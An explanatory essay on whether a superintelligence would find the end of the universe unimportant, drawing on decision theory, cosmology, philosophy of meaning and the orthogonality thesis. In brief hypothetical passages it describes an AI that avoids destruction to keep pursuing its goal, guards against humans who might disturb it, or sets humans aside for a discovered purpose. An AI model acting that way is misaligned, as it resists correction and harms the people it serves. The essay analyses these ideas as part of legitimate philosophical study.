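# Would a superintelligence care about the end of the universe?

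## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far better than any human at reaching goals across nearly all domains. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions for their results, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for decades about what a superintelligence would want. Some people expect that it would consider even the end of the universe unimportant. No published text appears to state the claim in those words, and it has no particular author.

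An adult does not cry over a burst balloon, and one can imagine a mind that would care as little about the end of the universe. Calling that event "unimportant" can mean at least three things, and the claim may be true of an agent in one sense and false in another. Telling these meanings apart takes a few terms from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes.

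### Terminal value, instrumental value and utility

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something it wants only because it helps to get something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives fun and delicious food as examples of terminal values and plastic as an example of an instrumental one, since people make plastic because it is useful and nobody loves it. In ordinary speech, people may call a value terminal even if it is a means to something else. In the Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a student who studies purely for the qualification has the job as a terminal value and good grades as an instrumental one, although the job presumably serves something further. When the agent is an AI, the term usually covers only what it wants for its own sake.

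An agent can work extremely hard for something it does not value in itself. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would step out of the way of a truck, even with no fear of death, because it would notice that a flattened robot can't deliver coffee. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that if getting flattened were the best way to deliver the coffee, the robot might accept its destruction more readily than a human would.

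A utility function puts all this into numbers. It is a rule that gives each possible history of the world a number, higher for histories that the agent prefers. A history is everything that happens from first to last, including how things finish, if they finish. Since no agent knows exactly which history will follow from an act, it works with expected utility, the average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

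EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

Here *a* is the act, *h* runs over the possible histories, P(h | a) is the probability of a history if the agent performs the act, and U(h) is that history's utility. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips in existence, and it must choose between 100 paperclips for certain and a 1% chance of 20,000. The gamble has an expected utility of 200, so the agent takes it, even though it has a 99% chance of getting nothing.

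An agent makes the same choices if a million is added to the utility of every history, or if every utility is doubled. The absolute size of the numbers therefore means nothing, and there is no threshold above which an event counts as "important" to an agent. To judge whether an event matters, one has to ask whether two histories that differ in that event get different utilities, and how large that difference is compared with the other differences the agent could make.

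Some agents do not have a utility function. According to the Alignment Forum entry, the notion of terminal value does not usefully apply to all AIs, and nobody knows how well it applies to living things. Humans, for example, have wants that conflict and change over a lifetime. The agents discussed below are simplified models of real ones.

### Four agents of equal intelligence

Four hypothetical superintelligences differ only in their goals. They know the same physics, plan equally well, have the same resources and make no mistakes in reasoning.

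- The Total agent wants as many paperclips as possible over the whole history of the universe. A paperclip made in a trillion years counts for as much as one made today.
- The Discounting agent also wants paperclips, but its goal has a discount rate, a yearly rate at which later outcomes lose weight. The rate is 1%, so a paperclip made a century from now counts for about 37% of one made today.
- The Errand agent wants one coffee delivered by noon today. Histories with the coffee on time get a utility of 1 and all others get 0. Nothing that happens after noon can change the number.
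- The Final-state agent cares only about how matter is arranged at the end of time. Let it want as much matter as possible in the form of paperclips at that point. Paperclips that rust away a day earlier are worth nothing to it. (If the universe has no last moment, this goal needs a further clause, for instance about the arrangement toward which matter settles.)

Paperclips are a stock example in this literature because they are clearly not something a wise being would naturally care about. Treating four agents with such different goals as equally intelligent assumes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal value. Some philosophers dispute this thesis. If the four are equally intelligent, any difference in how they regard the end of the universe must come from their goals.

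### Three meanings of "unimportant"

In the first meaning, the end has no weight in the agent's terminal values, so its utility function gives the same number to any two histories that differ only in whether or how the universe ends. The Total agent fits this description. It has no preference between two histories with the same number of paperclips, even if one ends in a violent collapse and the other continues forever, empty. But if it discovered a way to delay the collapse by a billion years and keep its factories running throughout, it would devote a great deal of its resources to the project, because more years mean more paperclips. The claim is true of this agent only in the first meaning, since the end is a dominant factor in its planning and the loss of everything might also be objectively terrible.

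The second meaning is that the end has little weight in the agent's present decisions, in that taking it into account would hardly ever change what the agent chooses. Suppose the Final-state agent, which cares only about the end, has proved that every act open to it leads to the same final arrangement of matter. All its options then have the same expected utility, so the end gives it no reason to do one thing today rather than another. A football fan who cares only about last night's match is in the same position this morning. Here the second meaning holds without the first, and again the end may have any degree of objective importance.

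In the third and last meaning, something is unimportant if it lacks objective importance, which is importance that would hold whatever any agent wanted. Philosophers have long disputed whether anything has such importance. If nothing does, the end of the universe is unimportant in this sense. But if the Final-state agent got back its power to steer matter, all of its terminal values and plans would still be about that end.

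The Errand agent fits, or very nearly fits, the first two meanings. It ignores the end of the universe as long as the end comes after lunch. People who make the claim probably have something close to this behaviour in mind, but they tend to picture a serene mind, and an Errand agent still without coffee at 11:55 would not be serene. An argument that establishes one of the meanings needs a further premise to support any conclusion about the other two.

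### How and when the universe might end

What the four agents have at stake depends on which end is coming and when. Physicists discuss four main candidates.

Heat death is the slow ending, in which no usable energy differences remain. In *How to Survive the End of the Universe*, a review of the literature up to 2019, Turchin points out that heat death is strictly the end of matter and processes, since the universe itself would go on. He puts it between 10^100 and 10^200 years away, after ordinary matter has decayed and black holes have evaporated.

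Estimates for the decay of matter have changed the most. On one earlier estimate, white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores that most stars leave behind, could last up to 10^1100 years if protons never decay. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom, 2024) gives a much shorter lifetime. Pairs of particles constantly appear in empty space and normally annihilate each other. Near a black hole, some of the particles escape and the black hole slowly loses energy, a process called Hawking radiation. Falcke and his co-authors argue that the curvature of space can separate the pairs even without a black hole's horizon, so dense stars must evaporate too. In their calculation, lifetime is proportional to density to the power −3/2, so an object a million times less dense lasts a billion times longer. Neutron stars, the densest kind of stellar remnant, would last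 about 10^68 years. White dwarfs would last longer, but still far less than 10^1100 years. The calculation treats stars as balls of uniform density, aims only at orders of magnitude, and depends entirely on the claim that no horizon is needed. If that claim is correct, dead stars will not delay the heat death, and the largest black holes will outlast them.

The other question is whether heat death gets its chance at all, and that turns on dark energy, the unknown something that makes up about 70% of the universe's energy and speeds up its expansion. In the standard model of cosmology its density never changes. Since 2024 there have been hints that it does. The most important come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which maps the positions of galaxies. In 2025 the DESI team combined its map with observations of exploding stars and of the afterglow of the Big Bang,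 and found a mismatch of 4.2 sigma with constant dark energy. (Sigma measures a discrepancy in units of the expected statistical error, and physicists usually want 5 before they speak of a discovery.)

Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that better calibration of the exploding stars has since reduced the mismatch to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. They translate 3.2 sigma into odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy, and conclude that the case is "Not Proven", a verdict from Scottish law. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) checks the galaxy evidence by grouping the DESI galaxies in three different ways, which gave 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 sigma. The effect therefore doesn't come from how the galaxies are sorted, though it could still come from an error in the other data sets. DESI completed its planned five-year survey in April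 2026, having mapped 47 million galaxies and quasars. The first papers on the full data are expected by 2027, according to *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

The dispute matters less for the fate of the universe than the headlines suggest. If dark energy is constant, the expansion settles into a steady exponential rate and distant galaxies disappear from view. If it is fading in line with the current best fits, matter becomes dominant again in about 6 billion years and the expansion keeps slowing but never stops. Heat death remains the leading forecast, and Lahav and Shah stress that the universe expands forever in both cases.

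A Big Crunch, in which expansion reverses and everything collapses, requires a further ingredient, such as a negative cosmological constant, a built-in energy of empty space that pulls inward instead of pushing outward. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, studied a model that combines such a constant with a very light hypothetical particle, the axion, which drives today's acceleration and then fades. With their best-fit numbers, expansion stops in about 11 billion years and the universe ends about 20 billion years from now, at an age of 33.3 billion. Such a surprisingly early end deserves some suspicion, because the data only loosely constrain the model's parameters and the case for adopting it relied on the 4.2 sigma figure, which has since come down. Estimates of this kind also vary widely with the model and the data. *Observable relics of the simple harmonic universe*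 (2019), which also considered negative constants, gives no lifetime below about 130 billion years and an average of about 420 billion. Lahav and Shah judge that the data do not favour the scenarios that end in a crunch, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, the most recent of these accounts, calls a crunch a "remote possibility".

In a Big Rip, dark energy grows denser with time until it tears apart galaxies, then planets, then atoms. Turchin cites a 2003 model that put this 20 billion years away. A rip requires the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density to fall below −1 and stay there long enough, and Lahav and Shah note that the ratio is not below −1 today. If dark energy is fading, that is evidence against a rip.

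Vacuum decay could in principle happen at any moment. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if it is not, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum could form somewhere and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Turchin credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with an argument, based on how late in cosmic history humans find themselves, that the chance of any such catastrophe in the next billion years is below 1%. Spread evenly over that time, this is less than three chances in a hundred trillion on any given day. Vacuum decay is also the only ending that could in theory matter to the Errand agent, because a bubble that arrived at 11:30 would stop it from getting the coffee.

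### Who has said something like it

The closest idea to the claim in circulation is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would stop wanting things. Readers of The Algorithmic Bridge, an online newsletter, debated an essay in which superintelligence comes to rest with no desires left. One reader likened this to enlightenment. Another asked for "the mechanism where intelligence self-neutralizes its goals", which is the right thing to ask for. In terms of terminal and instrumental value, a third reader's point was that an agent whose only terminal value was eternal rest would still have instrumental reasons to worry about humans who might disturb it and cosmic forces that can smash a planet, and this could keep it very busy.

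Others have asserted the opposite of the claim at least as confidently. Miessler, in *The Inevitable Purpose of AI Will Be Jailbreaking the Universe*, a post on his personal blog, predicts that the primary mission of a true AI will be to escape the events that end life, the worst of which is heat death. The physicist Frank Tipler went further. According to Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, he argued in a 1994 book that a godlike machine at the end of time would resurrect every creature that ever lived. Turchin is more careful and presents a choice. An advanced civilisation could use the remaining time and matter to produce as much value as possible before the end, or to find a way to survive it. He compares the second course to Pascal's wager, the argument for betting on God because the possible reward is infinite, and suggests writing survival of the end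 into the goals of a future superintelligent AI. Designers would not need this recommendation if every superintelligence were bound to want survival anyway.

Both positions appear in an online forum thread about whether an AI could live forever. According to the opening post, the AI's main instrumental goal is to find out how to outlast the universe if that is possible, and otherwise its task is to create as much utility as possible before it dies. One participant objected that this assumes living longer always serves the agent's values better, when further millennia might add very little after the first couple. The reply was that immortality, if possible at all, has infinite value, so any finite chance of it overrides everything else.

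The two sides are describing different utility functions. The Total agent's utility keeps rising as long as there are paperclips to make, so the opening post is about right for that agent. The Errand agent's utility stops changing at noon, so the objection applies, with hours in place of millennia. Neither side said which sort of agent it meant, and greater intelligence alone does not settle that unless the orthogonality thesis is false. The claim that any chance of immortality overrides everything else also requires a utility function with no upper limit and a willingness to let an infinite payoff outweigh every ordinary consideration. Another comment in the thread gives a human example. Someone who treated reaching old age as an overriding imperative could never walk down a street with a 1% risk of a mugging and a 1% risk that the mugging ends in a shooting, a combined risk of one in ten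 thousand.

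## Whether a universe that ends makes everything in it unimportant

One way a superintelligence might come to regard the end of the universe as unimportant is by discovering that it is. Perhaps a mind that could take in all of space and time would see that nothing in it has objective importance, the kind that holds whatever any agent wants. The usual argument for this starts from the size of the universe and the fact that it ends:

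1. The universe is vast, and it will end.
2. Once it has ended, nothing that happened in it will have left a trace.
3. What leaves no lasting trace does not matter.
4. So nothing that happens in the universe matters.
5. The end could matter only because of what it destroys, so the end does not matter either.

*Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Kahane 2013) quotes several writers who accept something like the view that nothing matters if everything eventually ends. The novelist Joseph Conrad wrote in an 1898 letter that the fate of a humanity condemned to perish "is not worth troubling about". The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig holds that if there is no God, humanity's eventual extinction means it makes no ultimate difference whether humanity ever existed.

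The last step is easy to overlook, but without it the end would be an exception to the argument, because no event leaves a more lasting trace than one after which everything stays gone. The word "vast" in the list adds nothing to the argument, since a universe the size of a village would also leave no traces if it ended. Showing that the universe's size makes things unimportant would take a separate argument.

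### Whether things must last in order to matter

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known reply in his 1971 essay *The Absurd*. People often say that nothing they do now will matter in a million years. Nagel answers that if this is true, then for the same reason nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now. That includes the fact that today's actions won't matter then, so that fact needn't trouble anyone today.

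This argument works well against the view that events matter less the further away they are in time, since the distance is the same in both directions. It is weaker against the premise about traces, because effects run only forwards in time. A pessimist can therefore say that later events affect how much earlier ones matter, but not the reverse. If a bridge collapses the day after it opens, the builders worked in vain, but their work doesn't make the collapse matter less.

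Nagel's other reply is stronger. He asks how lasting forever would help. If a life of seventy years is absurd, he suggests, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd. Suppose something done today leaves a trace that lasts forever. The trace matters either for its own sake or only because of further traces. If it matters for its own sake, then some things can, and the pessimist has to explain why a good afternoon is not one of them. If it matters only because of further traces, the same question arises about those, and the chain never reaches anything that matters for its own sake. On that view, nothing would matter in an endless universe either, so the argument doesn't depend on the universe ending.

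Nagel thought life is absurd because people take their lives seriously, yet can step back and see that seriousness as open to doubt. Neither the seriousness nor the ability to step back depends on how long anything lasts.

The premise about traces holds only for the Final-state agent, which cares about something only if it leaves a trace in the final arrangement of matter. It holds because of that agent's goal, and the other three agents could know all the same facts without adopting that goal. The goal also leads to the opposite of the pessimist's conclusion, because an agent that has it cares only about the end.

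### Small shares and small values

The argument from size requires the premise that a vanishingly small part of the universe does not matter. Kahane takes the feeling behind this premise seriously and explains it by distinguishing value from significance. An hour of agony is bad because of how it feels, and it is equally bad in a small universe and an infinite one. Significance, in his sense, is how much attention a thing deserves given everything else of value in view, so it can fall while the thing's value stays the same. A tragedy that fills several pages of the Didcot Gazette might get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in the annals of England, though it was no less terrible for the people in it.

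Suppose the lives in one village have a total value of 1,000. If that village is all there is, it holds 100% of the value in the universe. If there are also 999,999 other villages just as good, its share falls to one in a million, but its value is still 1,000, and so is the loss if it burns down. An agent that maximises expected utility would react to the fire in the same way in both universes, because the other villages add the same amount to every outcome it is choosing between. They would affect its choice only if it could use the water for fighting the fire to save one of them instead.

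Humanity's share of the value in the universe depends on how much other sentient life there is, and empty space has no effect on it. Kahane points out that almost all of the known universe is empty. If life on Earth is the only sentient life, it has practically all the value there is, however many galaxies surround it, and its extinction might be the end of value in the universe. If there are many other civilisations, humanity's share is small. Nobody knows which is the case. Kahane assumes that lifeless things have little or no value in themselves. Otherwise, he says, the beauty of trillions of unseen canyons on other planets might outweigh all the suffering on Earth, which he finds absurd. Most people would agree, but a pessimist could reject this appeal to shared conviction.

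Even if the loss of a village or a planet matters little because each is a small part of the universe, the end of the universe would destroy everything of value that is left. There may not be much left. A heat death that arrives long after the last mind has gone would destroy nothing that anyone had reason to protect. But it would be harmless because the universe was already empty, not because the universe is large.

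Whether objective value exists doesn't depend on how large the universe is or how long it lasts. Some philosophers think that a purely natural world has no room for objective value. Kahane observes that if they are right, there would be none even in a universe the size of a matchbox, or in one that began five minutes ago. Objective value would exist even in an infinite and silent universe if they are wrong. A superintelligence might one day settle this question, but not by measuring the universe or working out when it ends.

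### The best case for the pessimist

The pessimist has a stronger argument when starting from how people actually value things. In *The Afterlife*, the lectures behind his book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this just because they won't be there to see it, and that many would also lose interest in what they were doing. People would be especially likely to lose interest in cancer research, since a cure may be decades away and would mostly benefit people living long afterwards.

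The asteroid also kills everyone's friends and children, and those deaths alone could explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Infertility does not require anyone to die early, yet he agrees with James that apathy and despair would spread. People already know that everyone now alive will die, and they do not treat it as a crisis. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to people than their own survival.

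Scheffler calls this a conjecture and admits that nobody can verify how people would react. Even if he is right about the reactions, they show only that many things would matter less to people who expected no successors, not that those things would be less valuable. To separate the two, he imagines that people in the infertile world could take a drug that made them believe, falsely, that humanity had a future. They would not expect the drug to make their work worthwhile again, so they seem to think that its value depends on humanity actually having a future. Scheffler allows that they could be wrong about this. He doubts that they are wrong about cancer research, but he is less sure about a historian's planned study of Bulgarian military history.

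Suppose that the value of each generation's activities comes entirely from the value of the next generation's. A pessimist can then argue that the last generation's activities are worthless because it has no successors, that the previous generation's are therefore worthless too, and so on back to the present. On this argument, an end in a trillion years would make present activities just as worthless as an end next week.

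Everything here depends on the word "entirely", as a toy model shows. (The model is only an illustration and is not Scheffler's.) Let *a* be the value that a generation's activities have on their own, and let each generation also gain a fraction *b* of the next generation's value. With *n* generations left, counting the present one, the value of the present generation's activities is

V(n) = a × (1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹) = a × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

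If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.9, the last generation gets 1. A generation with ten left, including itself, gets about 6.5, and one with a hundred left gets 9.9997. If humanity never ended, each generation would get 10. In this model, an imminent end greatly reduces the value of what people do, while an end a few thousand years away barely reduces it for the present generation. But if *a* = 0, every generation before a final one gets exactly zero, which is the pessimist's result.

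So the pessimist has to claim that anything valuable gets all its value from the future. But Scheffler himself says that relief from severe pain would matter just as much in an infertile world, and he expects friendship to keep much of its importance too. The premise is therefore false as a claim about everything, though a great deal of what people care about may well depend on having successors.

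Scheffler also lists the survival of humanity among the things that would keep their importance. If people learned that there would be no future generations, they would still care enormously about that, even as their research and traditions came to seem pointless. In Scheffler's account, the end is the reason other things lose their importance, whereas in the numbered argument it loses its own importance along with everything else.

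### Thirty years and a billion years

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His mother objects that Brooklyn is not expanding. Shermer (2018), in *Alvy's Error and the Meaning of Life*, sides with her and says the boy's mistake is to judge something's purpose at the wrong level of analysis. But Scheffler, interviewed for Central Florida Public Media's *A Philosopher's Afterlife* (2013), said that "Alvy might have a point" if the universe had only a decade or two left. Shermer's diagnosis is therefore too quick, since an earlier end would change the date but not the level of analysis.

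Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of Scheffler's book, separates two easily confused worries, that the world will end soon and that it will end at all. There is good reason to treat them differently. Homework is useful over a working life, which an end in thirty years would shorten but an end in a billion years would not. Even a cure for cancer that took two centuries to find would provide almost all of its benefit before the sun died. The toy model leads to the same conclusion for projects that each generation hands on to the next.

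These reasons concern the projects of people alive now, so they don't explain why hardly anyone minds whether the end comes in one billion years or a hundred billion, even though 99 billion years of possible lives depend on it. One answer is that the date makes no difference. Scheffler reports an argument by the philosopher James Lenman that, since humans will die out at some point, it doesn't matter from an impersonal standpoint when they do, although each generation has its own reasons for preferring a later date. Kahane takes the opposite view, that a longer existence would be better.

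Scheffler is not sure that people have a reason for their calm about the distant end of the universe. He suspects that they don't know how to fit "billions of years" into judgements they normally make on the scale of a human life. If he is right, some of the calm comes from a limit of the human imagination, which a superintelligence presumably would not have. The Total agent, which counts every paperclip ever made, would easily grasp the difference between one billion years and a hundred billion, and would care about it a great deal. So the human lack of interest in the distant end is poor evidence that a greater mind would be even less interested.

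### Weinberg's remark and Dyson's retort

The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote near the end of *The First Three Minutes*, his 1977 book about the early universe, that "the more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless." The sentence became famous, and it is easy to read as a physicist's discovery that nothing matters.

Weinberg meant only that the methods of science will not reveal any point in the universe, as he explained in the PBS interview *Steven Weinberg*. He added that people can still give it one by loving each other, making discoveries and creating works of art. He told Scientific American in 2009 that science cannot establish that there is no point, only that it has failed to find one. The book itself was bleaker, and in the lines that The New Atlantis quotes from it, the only consolation is research, which lifts human life "a little above the level of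 farce". But in none of these did he claim to have discovered that nothing matters. A superintelligence with better physics might also fail to find a point, and its failure would be no more informative than Weinberg's.

The mathematician and physicist Freeman Dyson quoted Weinberg's sentence in lectures he gave in 1978. If Weinberg was speaking for the twentieth century, Dyson replied in *Time without end* (1979), "then I prefer the eighteenth". His main answer was a calculation, which he used to argue that life in a forever-expanding universe could continue without end on a finite store of energy. He contrasted Weinberg's universe with one "growing without limit in richness and complexity".

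Dyson's argument denies that everything must end, but it doesn't challenge the premise that what ends does not matter. Dyson may have accepted that premise. According to *The Universe. What's the Point?*, an essay on Weinberg's remark, he shared the feeling that in a doomed universe "we might as well give up". If so, his optimism depends on the physics turning out well. Weinberg's position, despite its reputation for gloom, doesn't depend on that, because people can love each other and make discoveries in a universe that is going to end.

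The astronomer Thomas Wright, whom Dyson cites as an eighteenth-century example, came close in 1750 to describing a vast mind that is unmoved by the end of worlds. Wright supposed that to the "great Author of Nature" the destruction of a world, or even of a whole system of worlds, might be no more than the most common accident is to us. He found the idea cheerful because there are so many worlds (he reckoned 170 million habitable ones in our galaxy alone) that their final days might be as frequent as birthdays are on Earth. His argument depends on each world being a small share of the whole, so it has some force when one world is lost and millions remain, but none when they all end at once.

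### How the reasoning goes wrong

A common mistake is to conclude that something has no value because it is a small share of the whole. If someone says that a war is nothing beside the Andromeda galaxy, but agrees that the same war would matter if Andromeda did not exist, they have only compared the war with something else. The war is the same in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show how bad it is. Arguments from the end of the universe can be tested in a similar way, by asking whether their conclusion would change if the universe never ended. If nothing would matter in an endless universe either, the universe's ending is not the reason for the conclusion.

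The other mistake is to infer that something is not wanted because it is not objectively important. Scheffler's discussion of games contains a counterexample. A Monopoly player may badly want a hotel on one of the squares while knowing that it has no importance outside the game. Scheffler remarks that news of humanity's imminent extinction would not make the hotel pointless, because in the relevant sense it was pointless already.

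Philosophers disagree about what would follow if there were no objective value. Bernard Williams held that things could still be important from the human point of view, which is the only one there is. Kahane replies that this depends on what "valuable" means. If it means "objectively valuable", then nothing would be valuable, however much people cared, though they would go on caring. The Total agent could accept that nothing matters objectively and keep making paperclips, because its utility function includes paperclips but not objective importance. Whether such a belief could change an agent's aims is a separate question. The belief would also give no reason to be serene, since serenity wouldn't matter either.

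This slide is hardest to notice when a writer calls something "unimportant" without saying to whom. Adding the missing words usually exposes it. For example, "the end of the universe is unimportant to the Final-state agent" is false, because that agent wants only a particular ending. Without the last four words, the same claim may sound wise.

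## Whether greater intelligence would change what an agent wants

If a superintelligence discovered that nothing has objective importance, it might carry on as before, or it might come to want very different things. If greater intelligence led every agent towards the same aims, all superintelligences would view the end of the universe the same way. Otherwise, each one's view would depend on the goal it started with.

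### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals (terminal values) on the other, where almost every point is a possible agent. A highly intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use to pursue any goal.

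The idea goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. New beliefs can still change instrumental desires. A reader's comment on *What might superintelligences value?*, an Oxford University Press blog post about Hume and Immanuel Kant, gives the example of someone who wants to drink what they think is a glass of gin, then learns that it is petrol. They no longer want to drink it, though presumably they would still like some gin.

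Intelligence improves an agent's beliefs and plans, but on Hume's view neither contains an attitude to the end of the universe. Suppose the four example agents learn that the universe will collapse in 20 billion years instead of fading out over 10^100 years. The Total agent speeds up its factories, because it has lost nearly all the time it expected to have. The Final-state agent starts preparing for a different last moment. The Discounting agent hardly reacts, since at 1% a year a paperclip made in 20 billion years counts for practically nothing. The Errand agent carries on boiling the kettle, since it will finish long before the collapse. All four draw the right conclusions from the same fact, and they react differently because they have different goals.

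Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, he says, an agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. It might also be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire.

In a blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), the philosopher John Danaher called these arguments hasty. He argued that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they supply decisive reasons, so other desires are unlikely to outweigh them. He also doubted that a great planner could lack moral knowledge, since good planning requires accurate beliefs. Finally, he objected that Bostrom describes the alien system as one that would pursue any given goal, which assumes the thesis it is meant to support.

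By the time of *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher had become more sympathetic to the idea that a superintelligence might lack the relevant moral beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued that natural selection rewards useful beliefs whether or not they are true, and a machine might likewise get what it wants while being ignorant or mistaken about morality. Danaher recommended proceeding "as if" the thesis is true, because the objections are uncertain and the risks are great. This is sensible advice for people deciding whether to build a superintelligence, but it gives no reason to believe the thesis, and we need such a reason to predict how a superintelligence would regard the end of the universe.

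### Possible agents and likely agents

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and an agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long. Other goals are too unwieldy, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He excludes both kinds and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. The claim covers all four example agents, since each goal fits into a sentence or two and none mentions intelligence.

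He argues mainly by listing what a critic would have to accept. If no efficient agent could have a certain goal, then even a being with unlimited resources could not design one that did, and neither could a human society with a million years and every incentive to succeed. The society could not pursue the goal itself either, because a society organised around a goal already behaves like an agent that has it. This last consequence is especially hard to believe. Suppose a powerful alien threatened to destroy humanity unless it made as many paperclips as possible before the end of time. People would build factories and consult cosmologists, and the threat would not make them any less intelligent.

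Armstrong also considers an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. Someone could give an AI of human ability any goal they liked and connect it to the Oracle. That AI could ask what would follow from each of its options and choose the one that best served its goal, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. A critic would have to explain why the Oracle's accurate predictions would be useful to agents with some goals but not others.

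These arguments show that such agents are possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. Bostrom makes this distinction in a footnote, saying that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be difficult in practice. Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that humans could build. For those he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little. Real systems will come from particular teams using particular methods, and those teams will probably aim at a narrow range of goals.

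The Final-state agent is a possible superintelligence that trial-and-error training would be unlikely to produce. Several of Armstrong's methods for building an agent rely on rewards or punishments that track its progress towards the goal. A trainer could check at noon whether the Errand agent had delivered the coffee, and could count the Total agent's paperclips as it made them. But nobody could reward the Final-state agent for succeeding, because no one could tell whether it had succeeded until the end of time. Its designers would have to write the goal in directly or let an Oracle predict the results.

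The thesis therefore refutes the claim that every superintelligence would find the end of the universe unimportant, since one possible counterexample is enough. It leaves open whether most of the superintelligences people might build would find it unimportant. That depends on how those agents would acquire their goals and whether anything would later change those goals.

### Concluding that nothing matters

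Danaher sets out an argument against the thesis that he calls the motivating-belief objection. In short form it runs:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its beliefs about value.
2. Accurate beliefs about value motivate the agent that holds them.
3. So there are goals that a sufficiently intelligent agent could not keep.

He has moral beliefs in mind, but a similar argument starts from nihilism, the view that nothing is objectively worth wanting. According to this argument, a superintelligence would see that nihilism is true and stop caring about anything, including the end of the universe.

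Danaher himself draws a different conclusion from nihilism. Following Nagel, he takes the nihilist to accept that all desires and projects are open to question, an attitude that education seems to encourage. He suggests that if nihilism is true and becomes more obvious as intelligence grows, it would support a kind of orthogonality. A nihilistic agent could not have an ultimate goal, but it could have any non-ultimate goal and "could do pretty much anything". He leaves open whether nihilism is true.

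Nihilism would lead to indifference only if believing that nothing matters removed the agent's desires. If it removed all of them, the agent would stop acting altogether and would have no reason even to contemplate the end of the universe calmly. It is also unclear why the belief would have this effect. If nothing matters, it doesn't matter whether the agent gives up its goal, so nihilism provides no reason to do so.

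The argument does work for an agent whose goal comes with a condition, such as wanting paperclips only if they are objectively worth having. Many people seem to want some things in this way. But such an agent would have to be completely certain of nihilism. Suppose it is 99% sure that nothing has objective value, and that in this case it gives every act a utility of zero. If V(a) is the utility of act *a* when objective value does exist, then

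EU(a) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × V(a) = 0.01 × V(a)

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that nothing has objective value. Its doubt multiplies every utility by 0.01, which leaves the order of its options unchanged, so it chooses exactly as it would if it were certain that objective value exists. If there is a good case for keeping the universe going in the remaining 1%, the agent will try to keep it going.

### Discovering what is good

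A superintelligence might instead discover that some things really are worth wanting. According to Oxford University Press' post, Kantians think that knowledge should change what rational beings want and that their desires would eventually converge. The post suggests this might happen because every rational agent wants knowledge, which helps with any goal. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe completely might find a God, a cosmic purpose or a reason why anything exists, and freely give up their earlier desires for its sake. The post warns that humans might be irrelevant to this purpose, in which case even machines designed to be friendly might reluctantly set them aside.

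We cannot say in advance what such a purpose would imply about the end of the universe. If the universe exists to reach a certain final condition, its end is the most important event of all. If the purpose was complete long before, the end might matter very little. One can test any argument of this kind by replacing "unimportant" with "supremely important" and seeing whether it works just as well. This one does, so it supports neither conclusion.

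One reader also objected to the post's account of Kant, because Kant's moral law is a formal principle and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. Agents that converged on Kant's principle might therefore limit the means they use without changing their goals. Armstrong mentions a related argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all the others. If the Total agent accepted this, it would have to stop taking people's houses for scrap metal. It could still make paperclips on uninhabited planets, and more time would still let it make more of them.

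In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) identifies three premises that an argument from moral truth needs: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and knowing it compels such an agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three, and Häggström, who is sceptical, calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Without the third premise, a superintelligence built to win at the board game Go could know that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments but care about Go instead.

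Armstrong adds that convergence would have to happen even when people were trying to prevent it. If designers with an immoral goal suspected that superintelligences tend to become moral, they would do everything they could to stop theirs from changing. He also asks why an agent that loses its intended goal should end up with one of a few particular goals, when accidents and faulty designs might just as well leave agents with a wider range of goals.

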